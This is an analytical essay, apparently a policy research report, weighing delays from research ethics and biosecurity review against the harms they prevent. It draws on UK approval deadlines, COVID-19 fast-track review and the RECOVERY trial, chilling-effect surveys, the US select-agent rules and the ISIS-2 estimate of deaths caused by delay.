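Clock stops can also hide delays. In New South Wales, committees often met their target when stopped time was excluded, but researchers waited far longer in total. The old British rule had the same weakness, because a committee could stop its clock by asking a question. The new rules make this harder by allowing only one request, but reviewers still have some control over when the last period begins. According to the Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs*, for studies that don't test medicines, the 10 days for a final answer start only when the committee has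 a complete response to every point.

Combined review adds another, smaller wait. According to the Health Research Authority's *The approvals process for applications*, the committee can email its questions as soon as they are ready, but the sponsor can't reply until the MHRA's questions have also arrived. The sponsor can draft answers in the meantime, so it should lose little time.

Protocols that raise more questions tend to wait longer, even when nobody manipulates the clock. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* examined protocols from 1994. The median wait was 16 days when the committee asked for no changes, 27 when it asked for minor ones and 48 when it asked for major ones. Only 31 percent of protocols were approved without changes. Limiting the rounds of questions may therefore save more time than limiting the number of days, provided that reviewers don't respond by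 rejecting more applications.

Deadlines give reviewers a motive to reject applications they still have doubts about. A British committee that is undecided on the last day can approve the trial or reject it, but it can't ask the sponsor for more information again. If the sponsor then reapplies, official figures that count each application separately would show two prompt decisions instead of one slow one. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Time Spent for Activation of Non-Profit Studies in Oncology in Italy* reports that 59 percent of applications to ethics committees succeeded before a national decree on clinical trial applications and 55 percent afterwards. That drop is too small to suggest a large rise in rejections, and the decree was a different reform from the British one.

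The new European limits could create a similar problem if authorities don't have enough staff to meet them. In Metro.cz's *Biotech Act*, a statement from the drug industry, Jana Hlaváčová of the Czech health ministry supports faster approval but says that passing the law won't be enough unless authorities have the capacity to meet its deadlines. Under the present EU rules, if the reporting country runs out of time on Part I, the sponsor still has no approval, so a shorter limit without more reviewers could make some trials slower.

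The British limits cover only the ethics committee and the MHRA. According to the Health Research Authority's *Guidance on changes to the clinical trials regulations*, they don't cover the separate approval that research in the health service in England and Wales may need. They also don't cover contracts, staff training or delivery of the drug at the hospital.

### One trial from submission to first participant

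Suppose a sponsor submits an ordinary drug trial in Britain under the new rules, the reviewers use all the time allowed, and the sponsor answers their questions in 20 days. Suppose also that hospital set-up takes 66 days, the median from the nine North American heart and circulation trials.

| Stage | Days | Running total | Does the deadline bind the reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials check the application | 7 | 7 | Yes |
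| Ethics committee and MHRA review it | 30 | 37 | Yes |
| Sponsor answers questions | 20 | 57 | No, the sponsor has up to 60 days |
| Reviewers consider the answers | 10 | 67 | Yes |
| Hospital prepares and enrols a patient | 66 | 133 | No |

The reviewers' deadlines cover 47 of the 133 days, or about 35 percent. If Parliament halved those deadlines, the first patient would join about 23 days sooner. The months spent writing the protocol come before the first row and also have no deadline.

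The trial would save even 23 days only if its contract were ready by day 67. In the North American trials, contracts took a median of 143 days. If this trial's contract took that long and negotiations began on the day of submission, the hospital would have its approval 76 days before its contract. The first patient would join around day 209, and halving the reviewers' time would not change that date.

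## Fast-tracked ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, ethics committees in several countries approved COVID-19 studies in a fraction of the usual time, with mostly the same members and rules. This is the closest thing to a test of how much of the usual wait is necessary, but it is imperfect because researchers, hospitals and regulators were also hurrying, and many had put their other work aside.

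### Approval times in 2020

The UK opened a fast track in early March 2020. By late June it had handled more than 300 applications, and approval took seven days on average instead of the usual 80, according to the Health Research Authority's *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2020). An ordinary application waited 18 days for the committee's review and another 62 for approval. On the fast track, those steps took two days and five days.

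The authority also advertised reviews in under 24 hours, but this applied only to the applications that England's Chief Medical Officer had identified as urgent, about a tenth of the total. These applications still needed approval after the review.

The Dutch figures are more informative because they separate the time ethics committees took from the time everyone else took. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* (IJkema, Janssens and colleagues, 2021) compared early COVID-19 studies with ordinary studies from the same months of 2019.

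| Days | Ordinary studies | COVID-19 studies |
|---|---|---|
| UK, average to approval | 80 | 7 (over 300 applications) |
| Netherlands, median total | 98 (443 studies) | 10.5 (28 studies) |
| Netherlands, median with the committee | 50 | 8 |

The median time Dutch committees spent on a review fell by about 42 days, but the median total time fell by more than 87. About half of the saving seems to have come from researchers answering questions almost at once, though this split is rough because medians don't subtract exactly. If the committees had worked at pandemic speed in 2019 but the researchers had not, the typical study would still have waited nearly two months.

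Gains elsewhere were smaller. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that one committee's median time for expedited protocols fell from 15.5 working days to 9.5. *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies* reports that Kenyan committees also became faster but generally missed their own targets, and that the national committee gave its first comments on new protocols five days late.

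### RECOVERY from protocol to first patient

RECOVERY, a British trial led by Peter Horby and Martin Landray at Oxford, tested existing drugs on patients in hospital with COVID-19. Most of the dates below come from Horby's evidence to the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (2024).

| 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 4 | Government funders invite proposals, and Horby applies to run a trial in China |
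| March 4 | Horby, Landray and the statistician Richard Peto aim to open a trial within two weeks |
| March 5 | The funder agrees to pay and asks them to consider moving the trial to the UK or EU |
| March 6 | Landray has a first draft of the new protocol |
| March 10 | The Chief Medical Officer endorses the plan |
| March 13 | The team applies for ethics and regulatory approval |
| March 17 | The ethics committee approves the trial |
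| March 19 | The first patient joins |
| March 23 | The committee confirms the addition of every health service hospital that may admit COVID-19 patients |
| March 31 | The trial has 151 patients at 30 hospitals |

Accounts differ on when the team began writing the protocol. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of drafting to March 9. In The BMJ's *RECOVERY trial*, Landray said the team wrote the protocol on a Tuesday, which would be March 10, and enrolled a patient nine days later. The ethics dates are more certain. The Health Research Authority's *RECOVERY trial* dates the ethics committee's opinion to March 17, four days after submission, including a weekend.

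Horby had helped to develop trials in Wuhan in January, and the team drew heavily on earlier large, simple trials for the new protocol. One model was the heart-attack trial ISIS-2, according to *Large simple randomized controlled trials*.

If approval had taken the normal 80 days, it would have come on June 1. In the real trial, recruitment for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, closed on June 8, and on June 16 the investigators announced that the drug cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. Recruitment passed 400 patients a day in April, then dropped quickly as the first wave ended. A trial that opened in June would have missed most of those patients and might have had to wait for the winter wave to get the same result. An extra 11 weeks of review could therefore have delayed the result by much longer than 11 weeks.

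NHS England estimated in March 2021 that dexamethasone had already saved 22,000 lives in the UK. That figure measures the value of the drug, not of its trial's fast approval, since another trial might have found the benefit. But late starts did stop some Dutch research. One investigator told IJkema's team that the study could have finished if it had started a month earlier. Instead, it was enrolling one patient every two weeks.

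### What made review faster

Committees stopped waiting for their next scheduled meeting. In Britain, volunteers joined temporary committees at very short notice and met online. Seven of the 16 Dutch committees with a fast track set up special subcommittees, and one met whenever one or two protocols had arrived. Members were easy to gather, even at weekends, because most of them were at home.

In Britain, applicants got advice before they applied, which helped reviewers prepare. In the Netherlands, 17 of 21 committee representatives said they had been lenient about incomplete applications. Some began with only the protocol and the main documents about the drug, as long as the rest arrived before final approval. The Dutch authorities also suspended the requirement for a handwritten signature on cover letters. Ordinary committees could keep these measures without reading protocols any less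 carefully.

The Health Research Authority reviewed studies while the Chief Medical Officer decided which ones to prioritize. The RECOVERY trial team applied to the ethics committee and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, on the same day. The MHRA says it received the Oxford vaccine trial's application on March 18 and had approved it by March 26.

British researchers also had the advantage of one ethics approval for the whole country. RECOVERY's request to add all the relevant hospitals reached the Cambridge East Research Ethics Committee (2020) on a Friday, and the committee confirmed it the following Monday. In American studies with a single ethics board, later sites often took months just to apply.

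RECOVERY's protocol was also unusually simple. The trial had one main outcome, death within 28 days, and a two-page information sheet for patients, according to Oxford Population Health. One Dutch investigator called the pressure to keep a study simple "a kind of blessing in disguise".

Priority is much harder to copy. The Health Research Authority received 30 percent fewer applications for other research, which freed staff and reviewers. RECOVERY's staff worked around the clock, which one of its leaders said could not last. Studies can't all have priority over one another, so the seven-day average can't be a realistic target for all research with the same staff.

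### The studies that waited

Five of the 21 Dutch committee representatives thought COVID-19 work had delayed the review of other studies. In group interviews, they said the worst delays were to amendments. They considered the harm minor because hospitals had halted much of that research anyway. IJkema's team did not examine how the delays affected those studies.

Other records suggest modest delays at the committees themselves. The Kyrgyz committee's median time for regular protocols rose from 9.5 working days to 11. *Carrying Out Rapid Qualitative Research During a Pandemic* reports that a research group seeking university approval for a survey faced significant delays after the rules on priority changed. The group was studying the pandemic, so even COVID-19 research could be given low priority.

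The larger losses in Britain came from decisions by funders and hospitals. *Chapter 9*, part of an official account of the UK's response, reports that the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds and supports clinical studies, temporarily stopped new non-COVID studies from starting. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, later told the inquiry that the country had taken years to restart its other trials. The Independent's *‘Volunteer spirit’ drove Covid vaccination campaign success, says Whitty* reports that he called this a "price to be paid" for moving all trial capacity to COVID-19. Approval times would show almost none of this loss, because a trial approved quickly still counts as a quick approval even if there are no nurses to run it.

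### Whether fast review was worse review

Nineteen of the 21 Dutch representatives said the quality of their review was as good as usual, but only 13 said they had been as strict as usual, and four said they had been less strict. One explained having let small points of wording pass, which would reconcile most of those answers. The survey was small, and the committees were judging their own work. Eighteen of the 20 investigators who replied were also satisfied, but applicants are poor judges of whether a committee was too lenient.

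The decisions are slightly better evidence. Dutch committees rejected two of the 28 COVID-19 studies and none of the 443 ordinary ones, so the fast track was not a formality. The committees may have refused proposals they would normally have sent back for weeks of revision. In March 2021 a British committee also gave an unfavourable opinion on a publicly funded trial of treatments for patients leaving hospital, according to the Health Research Authority's *HEAL-COVID trial*.

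Some applications suffered from haste. A third of the Dutch representatives thought the submissions were worse than usual, and one said another three weeks would have improved some protocols. Researchers soon submitted amendments, partly because they had rushed and partly because they were learning about the disease and needed more hospitals to find enough patients. A count of amendments would therefore exaggerate the harm done by rushing. The Dutch study did not count amendments or retractions, so it can't show whether hurried approvals led to more unreliable results.

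RECOVERY also had strong protections for patients after approval. An independent committee reviewed deaths and side effects every two weeks, whereas such committees usually meet every six to twelve months. It first met on March 31, 12 days after the first patient joined, so enrollment did not have to wait for its first meeting. The drugs' side effects were already well known, which made a quick start easier to justify than it would have been for a new compound.

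### Trials too small to give an answer

Dutch committee members worried more about the number of studies than about how any one study was reviewed. They saw overlapping proposals, and one member said that all the drug trials were struggling to find enough patients. Some patients were in several studies at once and gave worrying amounts of blood, until one hospital began to register all its studies centrally. These accounts come from interviews and don't show how many trials failed.

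Dividing patients among many trials can leave each trial too small to show whether a drug works. About a quarter of RECOVERY's patients were dying. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a fifth, the investigators wanted 2,000 patients on the drug and 4,000 on usual care. Suppose ten separate trials, each with a sensible protocol and a proper consent form, had divided those 6,000 patients equally. With such a drug, each trial would have had about 40 deaths among 200 treated patients and 100 among 400 on usual care, a difference that chance could easily hide or produce.

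An ethics committee can reject a trial that won't recruit enough patients. Many Dutch committees considered this, but they often didn't know which other studies needed the same patients. The UK's Health Research Authority tried to publish a summary of each COVID-19 study within three days of approval, and it asked researchers to check for duplicates themselves. This helped researchers who wanted to avoid repetition, but it didn't make anyone responsible for choosing between two acceptable trials.

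In Britain, the NIHR, rather than ethics committees, decided which studies got priority support. From September 2020 to July 2021, an expert panel considered 336 proposals for treatments to test and recommended 30. Horby thinks this spared the UK the "chaotic and wasteful research" of much of the world. He has a stake in the question because he led RECOVERY, the trial that benefited most, but the comparison with American practice supports him. More than 100,000 US patients received plasma from recovered patients outside any randomized trial. RECOVERY randomly assigned 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care and found no benefit from plasma. Other countries seem to have lacked mainly coordination, although ethics committees could have prevented some of the waste if they had had better information.

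Poor coordination could also delay testing after reviewers had approved it. Horby's team began asking to test the antiviral molnupiravir in October 2021, after the government had disbanded the expert panel. The panel met again and recommended the drug on December 13, and the ethics committee and regulator approved the change by December 20. The health department then took until January 18 to agree to supply the drug. The trial enrolled only 923 patients in the molnupiravir comparison, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

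### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. This lets them test a vaccine on a small group within a known period, without waiting for thousands of people to be exposed to the virus by chance. Supporters thought the pandemic's toll justified the risk to informed volunteers. According to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*, more than 100 scientists and others, including 15 Nobel laureates, called for such trials in an open letter to the UK authorities on October 14, 2020.

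The usual safeguard in a challenge study is an effective treatment ready at the first sign of trouble, but no drug could reliably stop a COVID-19 infection. Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues called for a systematic assessment of the risks in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* (2020), which was difficult while knowledge of the disease kept changing. The British study limited the danger by recruiting people aged 18 to 30 without known risk factors.

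The study began in March 2021, nearly five months after the letter. The letter was not an application, so that interval doesn't measure how long the ethics committee took to review the study. *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'* (Chiu and Hampshire, 2025) describes how the investigators had also consulted the public and worked through the World Health Organization's ethical criteria. Much of that work would have been right even without a committee. By March, Britain was already vaccinating its population, so the study came too late to speed up the first vaccines. Extra meetings could have shortened the wait for a decision, but they couldn't have settled how much risk a healthy volunteer may accept.

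### What lasted

In January 2021 the UK began a fast track for other research, limited to early-stage and international drug trials. A dedicated committee of experienced members with a paid chair reviewed the applications. Bethell, then the innovation minister, said the aim was to cut the legal limit of 60 days by 75 percent, to 15 days. The Health Research Authority reports that the median from January to October 2021 was 14 days, compared with 28 for ordinary full review. The track therefore met its target, but it cut the usual time by only half, and some of that saving may reflect better-prepared applicants. It later became part of combined review.

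By January 2022, the emergency service had shrunk and accepted new COVID-19 studies only if they met set criteria and would produce results within a year, according to the Health Research Authority's *Fast track review guidance for COVID-19 studies* (2022). Funders wound down the pandemic trial networks and asked RECOVERY to return unspent money, although Horby had proposed using it to study influenza. The trial continued and now tests treatments for influenza and pneumonia.

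In 2025, UK ethics committees completed reviews of commercially sponsored studies in a record low of 29 days, while total applications rose by 3.1 percent, according to the NHS R&D Forum's *Applications reviewed faster than ever in 2025* (2026). This was before shorter legal limits took effect in April 2026. The 29-day figure isn't directly comparable to the old 80-day average, which measured the time to full approval and covered other kinds of study. But it is close to the 28-day median for full review in 2021, so most of the improvement in ordinary ethics review may have come by then.

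## Studies never proposed and other costs that approval times miss

If researchers with difficult studies stop applying to a review board, the remaining applications are easier, the average approval time falls, and the board seems to have improved. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, asked scientists and safety staff what they had lost because of US biosecurity rules. The answers included redirected research, lost training and colleagues who left the field, but the team found little if any numerical data on these effects.

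### Researchers' time and weaker designs

The hours researchers spend on applications are the easiest of these burdens to measure, because a university could ask a sample of applicants to keep a diary. Asking them afterwards takes less effort but is less reliable, because people tend to remember their worst application. Both methods overstate the burden of review, since some of the hours go into planning that a good study would need anyway.

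Counting only the applicant's hours understates the cost of approval. *Research approvals iceberg* describes a "low-key" study in England that needed 89 professionals to approve it. If each spent an hour on it, together they would have spent more than two weeks of full-time work. Berger's team also points out that an estimate should include every proposal that reviewers read, even those that turn out to fall outside the policy. An estimate for the 2026 gain-of-function policy would have to include the time every applicant spends confirming that a project isn't covered.

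Reviewers can also make a study worse, for example by cutting the questions that mattered most or excluding the patients it was about. To measure this, a university could give independent scientists the submitted and approved versions of a protocol, without saying which is which, and ask which would answer the research question better. The comparison would miss changes researchers made before applying because they expected an objection, so it would probably underestimate the damage.

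One survey suggests that changes made in response to ethics committees help studies more often than they hurt them. *Dealing with Ethical Concerns in Suicide Research* surveyed Australian researchers after an ethics committee had raised concerns about their work. About half said that dealing with the concerns had improved the study, a third saw no effect, and one in five saw a negative one. In the end, 94 percent could go ahead. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 33 people, so one in five would be about seven researchers. Anyone who had given up on suicide research because of the committees was also less likely to be in the sample. Changing a plan to avoid a restriction can also work out well, as it did for Genentech with synthetic insulin genes.

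### Abandoned projects and avoided topics

Committee records show some abandoned projects. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* covers 45 months at a tropical medicine faculty in Thailand, where 13 studies were withdrawn, some by the researchers and some by the committee after a long silence. The count doesn't separate people who gave up on the review from people who lost their funding, and it leaves out anyone who gave up before applying. A university with an online system could count the applications researchers opened but never submitted, though some of those would be duplicates or projects that failed for other reasons.

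Surveys can reach people who never applied. In *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*, an online survey about health services research in the UK, 75 respondents said that approval processes had changed or deterred research. Some had avoided studies involving contact with patients. The figure comes from written comments, which people with a grievance are the most likely to leave, so it shows that deterrence happens but not how often.

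Students have a particular reason to avoid review because their deadlines are fixed. In *Factors Affecting Student Satisfaction With an Undergraduate Research Project*, five students, or 8 percent, mentioned difficulties with ethical approval. The complaints included rejections that delayed a project and an approval requirement that discouraged students from collecting their own data. The true share could be higher, since a student whose supervisor suggests a literature review at the first meeting may never learn that approval was the reason. A department could instead count how many dissertations used new interviews or surveys before and after it changed its approval rules. It would need to compare itself with a department whose rules stayed the same, because free online data would have drawn some students away from interviews anyway.

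The most useful survey on avoided topics concerns political pressure rather than ethics review. In 2003, members of the US Congress attacked NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, and a list of more than 250 grants circulated. NIH defended all of them, and none lost its funding. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, later surveyed the 162 scientists involved, and 82 replied. Half of the respondents now removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from their applications. Seventeen percent had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and four people had changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy.

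Of the 162 scientists surveyed, 82 replied, and 14 of those (17 percent) reported dropping a study. The true share among all 162 could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the others had dropped one, to 58 percent, if all of them had. Scientists who were angry about the attack may have been keener to reply, while those who had left research were harder to reach, so the 17 percent could be too high or too low.

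Surveys about ethics boards can have much lower response rates. *Evaluation of a University's Institutional Review Board Based on Campus Feedback* reported a response rate of 8 percent, and most of the respondents were undergraduates. At that rate, the same calculation would give a range too wide to be useful for almost any answer.

### The select-agent rules

The best attempt to measure these effects from publications alone concerns the US rules on select agents, which are pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, that the government lists as severe threats. The rules began after a man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse 2015). At first they covered only laboratories that sent or received the agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress required laboratories that merely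 possessed a listed agent to register, and barred some categories of people from handling one. Under these rules the government mainly approves places and people, rather than individual studies as an ethics board does.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports the number of papers per million dollars of US research funding.

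| Papers per $1 million | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarize the result as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But the cost per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, by about half, even though the select-agent rules didn't apply to it. Dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. The anthrax figure is sensitive to rounding, because a reported 3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5.

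Researchers who worked under the rules were sure that the rules slowed their work. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that projects took twice as long because of the paperwork. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. They also spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said her clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010 new staff waited six to nine months for access even to the lower-security laboratory where they trained, though some of the Army's requirements went beyond the federal rules. If doubling the time also doubled the cost of a paper, paperwork could explain all of the extra rise for Ebola but only part of it for anthrax.

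### How the funding surge distorts the comparison

The laws arrived at the same time as a large increase in funding. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, says that NIH spending on research into bioweapons agents rose about thirtyfold, from $53 million in 2001 to more than $1.6 billion in 2008. A field can't turn that much new money into papers at its old rate. Much of the money pays for new buildings and for training people who have never handled the pathogen. Papers follow years later, if at all, because some of the work aims to produce a vaccine instead. If funding for a pathogen rose tenfold and the number of papers only doubled, the cost per paper would rise fivefold even without new rules.

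*Klebsiella* can't correct for this because it had no comparable surge in funding. A better control would be a pathogen that received a similar surge but stayed off the list, if one exists. *Klebsiella* shows what happened to an ordinary bacterium over the same years, when funding for research on such bacteria was itself in dispute. Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers* reports that 758 microbiologists claimed in 2005 that biodefence money was displacing grants for other research on bacteria and yeast. The NIH institute for infectious diseases, NIAID (2005), replied that its funding for other research had risen every year. Dias and colleagues also couldn't match grants to individual papers, so the early figures may include papers funded by other sources.

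All this probably makes the rules look more burdensome than they were. But the surge also hides any deterrence. The numbers of papers, authors and new authors all rose after 2002, and US institutions collaborated more. No small group of approved "gatekeeper" institutions came to control the field, though some people had predicted it. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of US scientists. But these are net figures. If the rules drove away 50 researchers and the money attracted 200, the field would still have grown by 150.

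Turnover among authors rose for the select agents but not for *Klebsiella*, which suggests that people were leaving. The rules may have driven scientists out, or newcomers may have arrived for one grant and left when it ended. Tracking only scientists who had published on anthrax or Ebola before 2001 would help distinguish these explanations. A study could check whether they stopped sooner than *Klebsiella* researchers of the same seniority, and whether they moved to another pathogen, country or job.

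The results on foreign collaboration are mixed. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited it, but the paper's abstract supports a narrower claim. Joint papers between US and foreign scientists increased for Ebola and decreased only for anthrax research that didn't involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The rules should have affected that research least. Scientists or their foreign partners may have been more cautious than the law required.

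### Comparisons that could find missing studies

A suspension at one institution offers a cleaner comparison than a national law, because similar institutions keep working. In February 2009 Hensley's institute froze its select-agent research after it found problems with its inventory, according to FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. With *Y* as the number of new studies per year, the estimated effect of such a suspension is

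(*Y* after − *Y* before at the suspended institution) − (*Y* after − *Y* before at similar institutions).

To measure deterrence, *Y* should be the number of new proposals in the years after research resumes, when scientists are free to work but have reason to be careful. The suspensions of human research at Duke and Johns Hopkins could be studied in the same way. However, they also frightened other universities. If researchers there became more cautious too, comparing them with researchers at the suspended universities would underestimate the effect. The suspended universities also differ from the rest because they did something that led to a suspension.

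Exemptions that begin at different times avoid some of these problems. Suppose one group of universities stops reviewing anonymous surveys this year and another group does so in two years. If surveys increase at each group just after its own change, the review was probably holding them back. Drawing lots for the order would be best, because universities that volunteer to go first may already have more survey researchers. Evaluators would have to count surveys carried out, not exempt protocols, which can increase just because existing kinds of study are reclassified. Reclassification could account for much of the rise in exempt protocols at US veterans' hospitals, for example.

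Researchers can look for avoidance by analyzing what scientists write. In early 2025, US agencies began to scrutinize grants that contained words from a list that included "diversity" and "climate change". In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) examined 14,412 economics working papers from 2020 to 2025. Economists usually release such papers before peer review, so journal editors couldn't have caused the change in wording. Many listed words have other meanings in economics, such as "equity" for shares, so the researchers used a language model to classify each use in an abstract by context.

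They then compared US universities that depend heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major government funder, with those that depend on it less. At the dependent universities, the probability that an abstract used a listed word about gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the others, a large drop given that only about 15 percent of their papers over the whole period had such content. When they compared each economist's papers with that economist's earlier ones, the estimated drop was 4.6 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The decline was about the same among papers that didn't acknowledge NSF money, and the number of papers didn't clearly fall.

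So avoidance is measurable, even among people whose grants weren't directly at stake. It is less certain that they changed what they studied. The drop appeared within six months, which is very little time for economists to choose new topics and finish papers on them. They may have reworded abstracts or held papers back. Rohner and colleagues also found declines in the full texts, but estimated them less precisely. Half of Kempner's respondents removed sensitive words, and most of those who did called the change cosmetic, but a count of those words would have recorded them all as avoiding the subject.

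For ethics review, tracking methods would be better than tracking words. A researcher can describe sex workers as "women at risk", but can't easily disguise a plan to interview them. Funders hold years of proposals, including rejected ones, and could check whether applicants switched from interviews to existing data when their university tightened its rules. They could run the same check on pathogen research to test the fear that the 2026 policy will have a chilling effect. But these proposals leave out projects for which no one sought funding, including most student projects.

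### Harmful studies that nobody proposed

Approval times understate the harm review does to research because they omit all these losses, but a count of missing studies would tend to overstate it because some of those studies should not be done. For example, a doctor tempted to repeat the secret cancer-cell injections in Brooklyn now knows that a board will read the protocol, and probably never writes one. The board then has no rejection on record, and a comparison of institutions would count the experiment as lost research.

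The same applies to milder cases. If an exemption led to a hundred more surveys, some might be valuable and others might store people's medical histories on an unprotected laptop. A university could audit the extra surveys to find out how many were of each kind. To assess studies that never happened, it could ask researchers to describe ideas they had dropped, mix these with approved protocols, and have a panel rate the risks and value of each without knowing which were which. Few researchers would volunteer a reckless idea, so the dropped ideas the panel saw would be safer than the full set that review had deterred.

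## Whether prevented harm repays the delay

The best-known estimate of deaths caused by research ethics rules comes from a heart attack trial. In 2011 Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer at Baylor College of Medicine, and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan calculated that 6,538 Americans died because the trial, ISIS-2, finished late. Other critics have since used the figure to support much broader claims, as Hunter complains. Nobody has a comparable figure for the deaths that review prevents.

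### The ISIS-2 calculation

ISIS-2 tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on 17,200 patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. Together the drugs cut deaths from heart and circulatory causes over the next five weeks by 42 percent. British doctors could get consent by simply mentioning that the patient would be in a research study, and they recruited about 6,000 people. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form in the middle of a heart attack, and only 400 joined. Whitney and Schneider built on an argument by Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, and multiplied four numbers:

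19,633 patients a month × 5.6% × 8 months × 75% ≈ 6,597 deaths.

The published total is slightly lower, probably because of rounding. A mortality reduction of 5.55 percent gives 6,538.

| Term | Where it comes from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 19,633 patients a month | 760,000 US hospital admissions in 1987, with 31 percent eligible for the drugs | The eligible share in 1987 was the same as in 1994–1996 |
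| 5.6% | Fall in the share of patients who died | Ordinary patients benefit as much as trial patients |
| 8 months | Time saved if the United States had recruited 177 patients a month, like Britain, instead of 12 | Consent rules caused the whole gap |
| 75% | Use of the drugs rose from at most 1 percent of eligible patients to 76 percent in 1998 | The trial caused the whole rise |

Doctors took up the treatment over several years, and the calculation assumes that the whole process ran eight months late. The deaths would therefore be spread over those years, not confined to the eight months before publication. If other trials or new guidelines would have persuaded some doctors anyway, the true number of deaths is lower.

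The length of the delay is the least certain input. Collins himself estimated six months, which gives about 4,900 deaths. The trial would have finished 20 months sooner if Americans had joined at the British per-capita rate, and a delay of that length gives about 16,300 deaths by the same formula. Whitney and Schneider concede that they can't prove how much of the delay came from the consent rules. They also left out patients in other countries, who waited just as long for the result.

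### Hunter's replies

Hunter answers that the calculation attributes to review the time it took to get informed consent, which researchers must get with or without a committee. He is right that the eight months were not a wait for approval. But some of that time may have been unnecessary, because a patient can give informed consent without reading 1,750 words. In an experiment by Lynn Epstein and Louis Lasagna, people who read a short consent form for a hypothetical study understood it better than people who read a long one. With a form somewhere between the British and American practices, researchers might have informed patients properly and recruited many more of them.

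The formula also applies to the wait before approval. Hunter calculates that delaying a trial like ISIS-2 by 77 days, the average wait in New South Wales, would have led to 2,087 deaths. This is the more relevant figure for judging prior review, though it holds only if nothing else was delaying the trial.

Hunter also objects that most trials are not like ISIS-2. Whitney and Schneider acknowledge that they chose a trial that turned out to save an unusual number of lives. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and Hunter says that delaying those loses no lives. This is slightly overstated, because a trial that exposes a useless or harmful treatment can save patients who would otherwise have received it. But the average number of lives lost to delay must be far below the ISIS-2 figure, particularly as many approved studies never produce a result. One British committee followed up the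 projects it had approved from 1970 to 1978 and found that researchers had completed 43 percent and abandoned 20 percent, with most of the rest still running.

Hunter also concludes that roughly the same number of lives are saved, because researchers do other work while they wait. That doesn't follow, even if the total amount of research stays the same. Suppose a field makes one discovery a year, and each discovery saves 100 lives every year from then on. If review delays each discovery by two months, the field still makes one a year, but each comes into use two months later, and about 17 more people die. That loss recurs every year for as long as the field keeps improving.

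An Australian estimate applies this logic without relying on a trial with spectacular results. Christie and colleagues started from 36,000 cancer deaths a year and a survival rate that was improving by about 1 percent a year, or 360 people. Ethics review of one cancer trial had taken two months, a sixth of a year, so they attributed 60 deaths a year to the delay. The figure is probably too high for Australian review alone, because they credited the whole improvement to research that waited for Australian committees, when much of it must have come from other countries or from better care. On the other hand, a new drug usually goes through several trials in sequence and can lose two months before each.

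First Things' *Human Subjects Research Ethics Protections Should Not Be Dilluted* (2011), a response to Whitney and Schneider, rejects this kind of arithmetic altogether. It argues that protecting participants has always mattered more than speed since the Nuremberg Code, the research rules that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. That is a good reason not to enrol people without their consent, however many lives doing so would save. But a month spent waiting for the next committee meeting doesn't itself protect anyone, so the argument is a much weaker defence of that delay.

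### What committees catch

The most direct evidence of benefit comes from the letters that committees send to applicants. In *Never mind the scientific quality, feel the ethics?*, Angell, Bryman and colleagues read 141 letters in which British committees had rejected an application or asked for changes. In 104 of them, the committee raised a scientific problem. One committee thought a study's exclusion rules would not reliably keep out people at risk of a severe reaction. Another noticed that the placebo group in a skin cream trial would go without a proven treatment.

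Those two letters may well have prevented harm, but many others raised smaller matters. In *Do research ethics committees identify process errors in applications for ethical approval?* (2009), Emma Angell and Mary Dixon-Woods found procedural violations in 74 percent of applications that had not passed at first review, missing information in 68 percent and slip-ups in 44 percent. Hunter infers from this work that most harms committees prevent are relatively minor. A committee prevents even these only if it is right and nobody else would have noticed the problem in time.

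Committees often disagree about the same application, which makes it harder to assume that their decisions are right. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2007) had three British committees independently review each of 18 applications, and the committees reached different decisions on seven. Their agreement was 0.286 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the sample was so small that the true value could be zero. When one committee approves a study that another rejects, either the first has missed a real problem or the second has obstructed a sound study.

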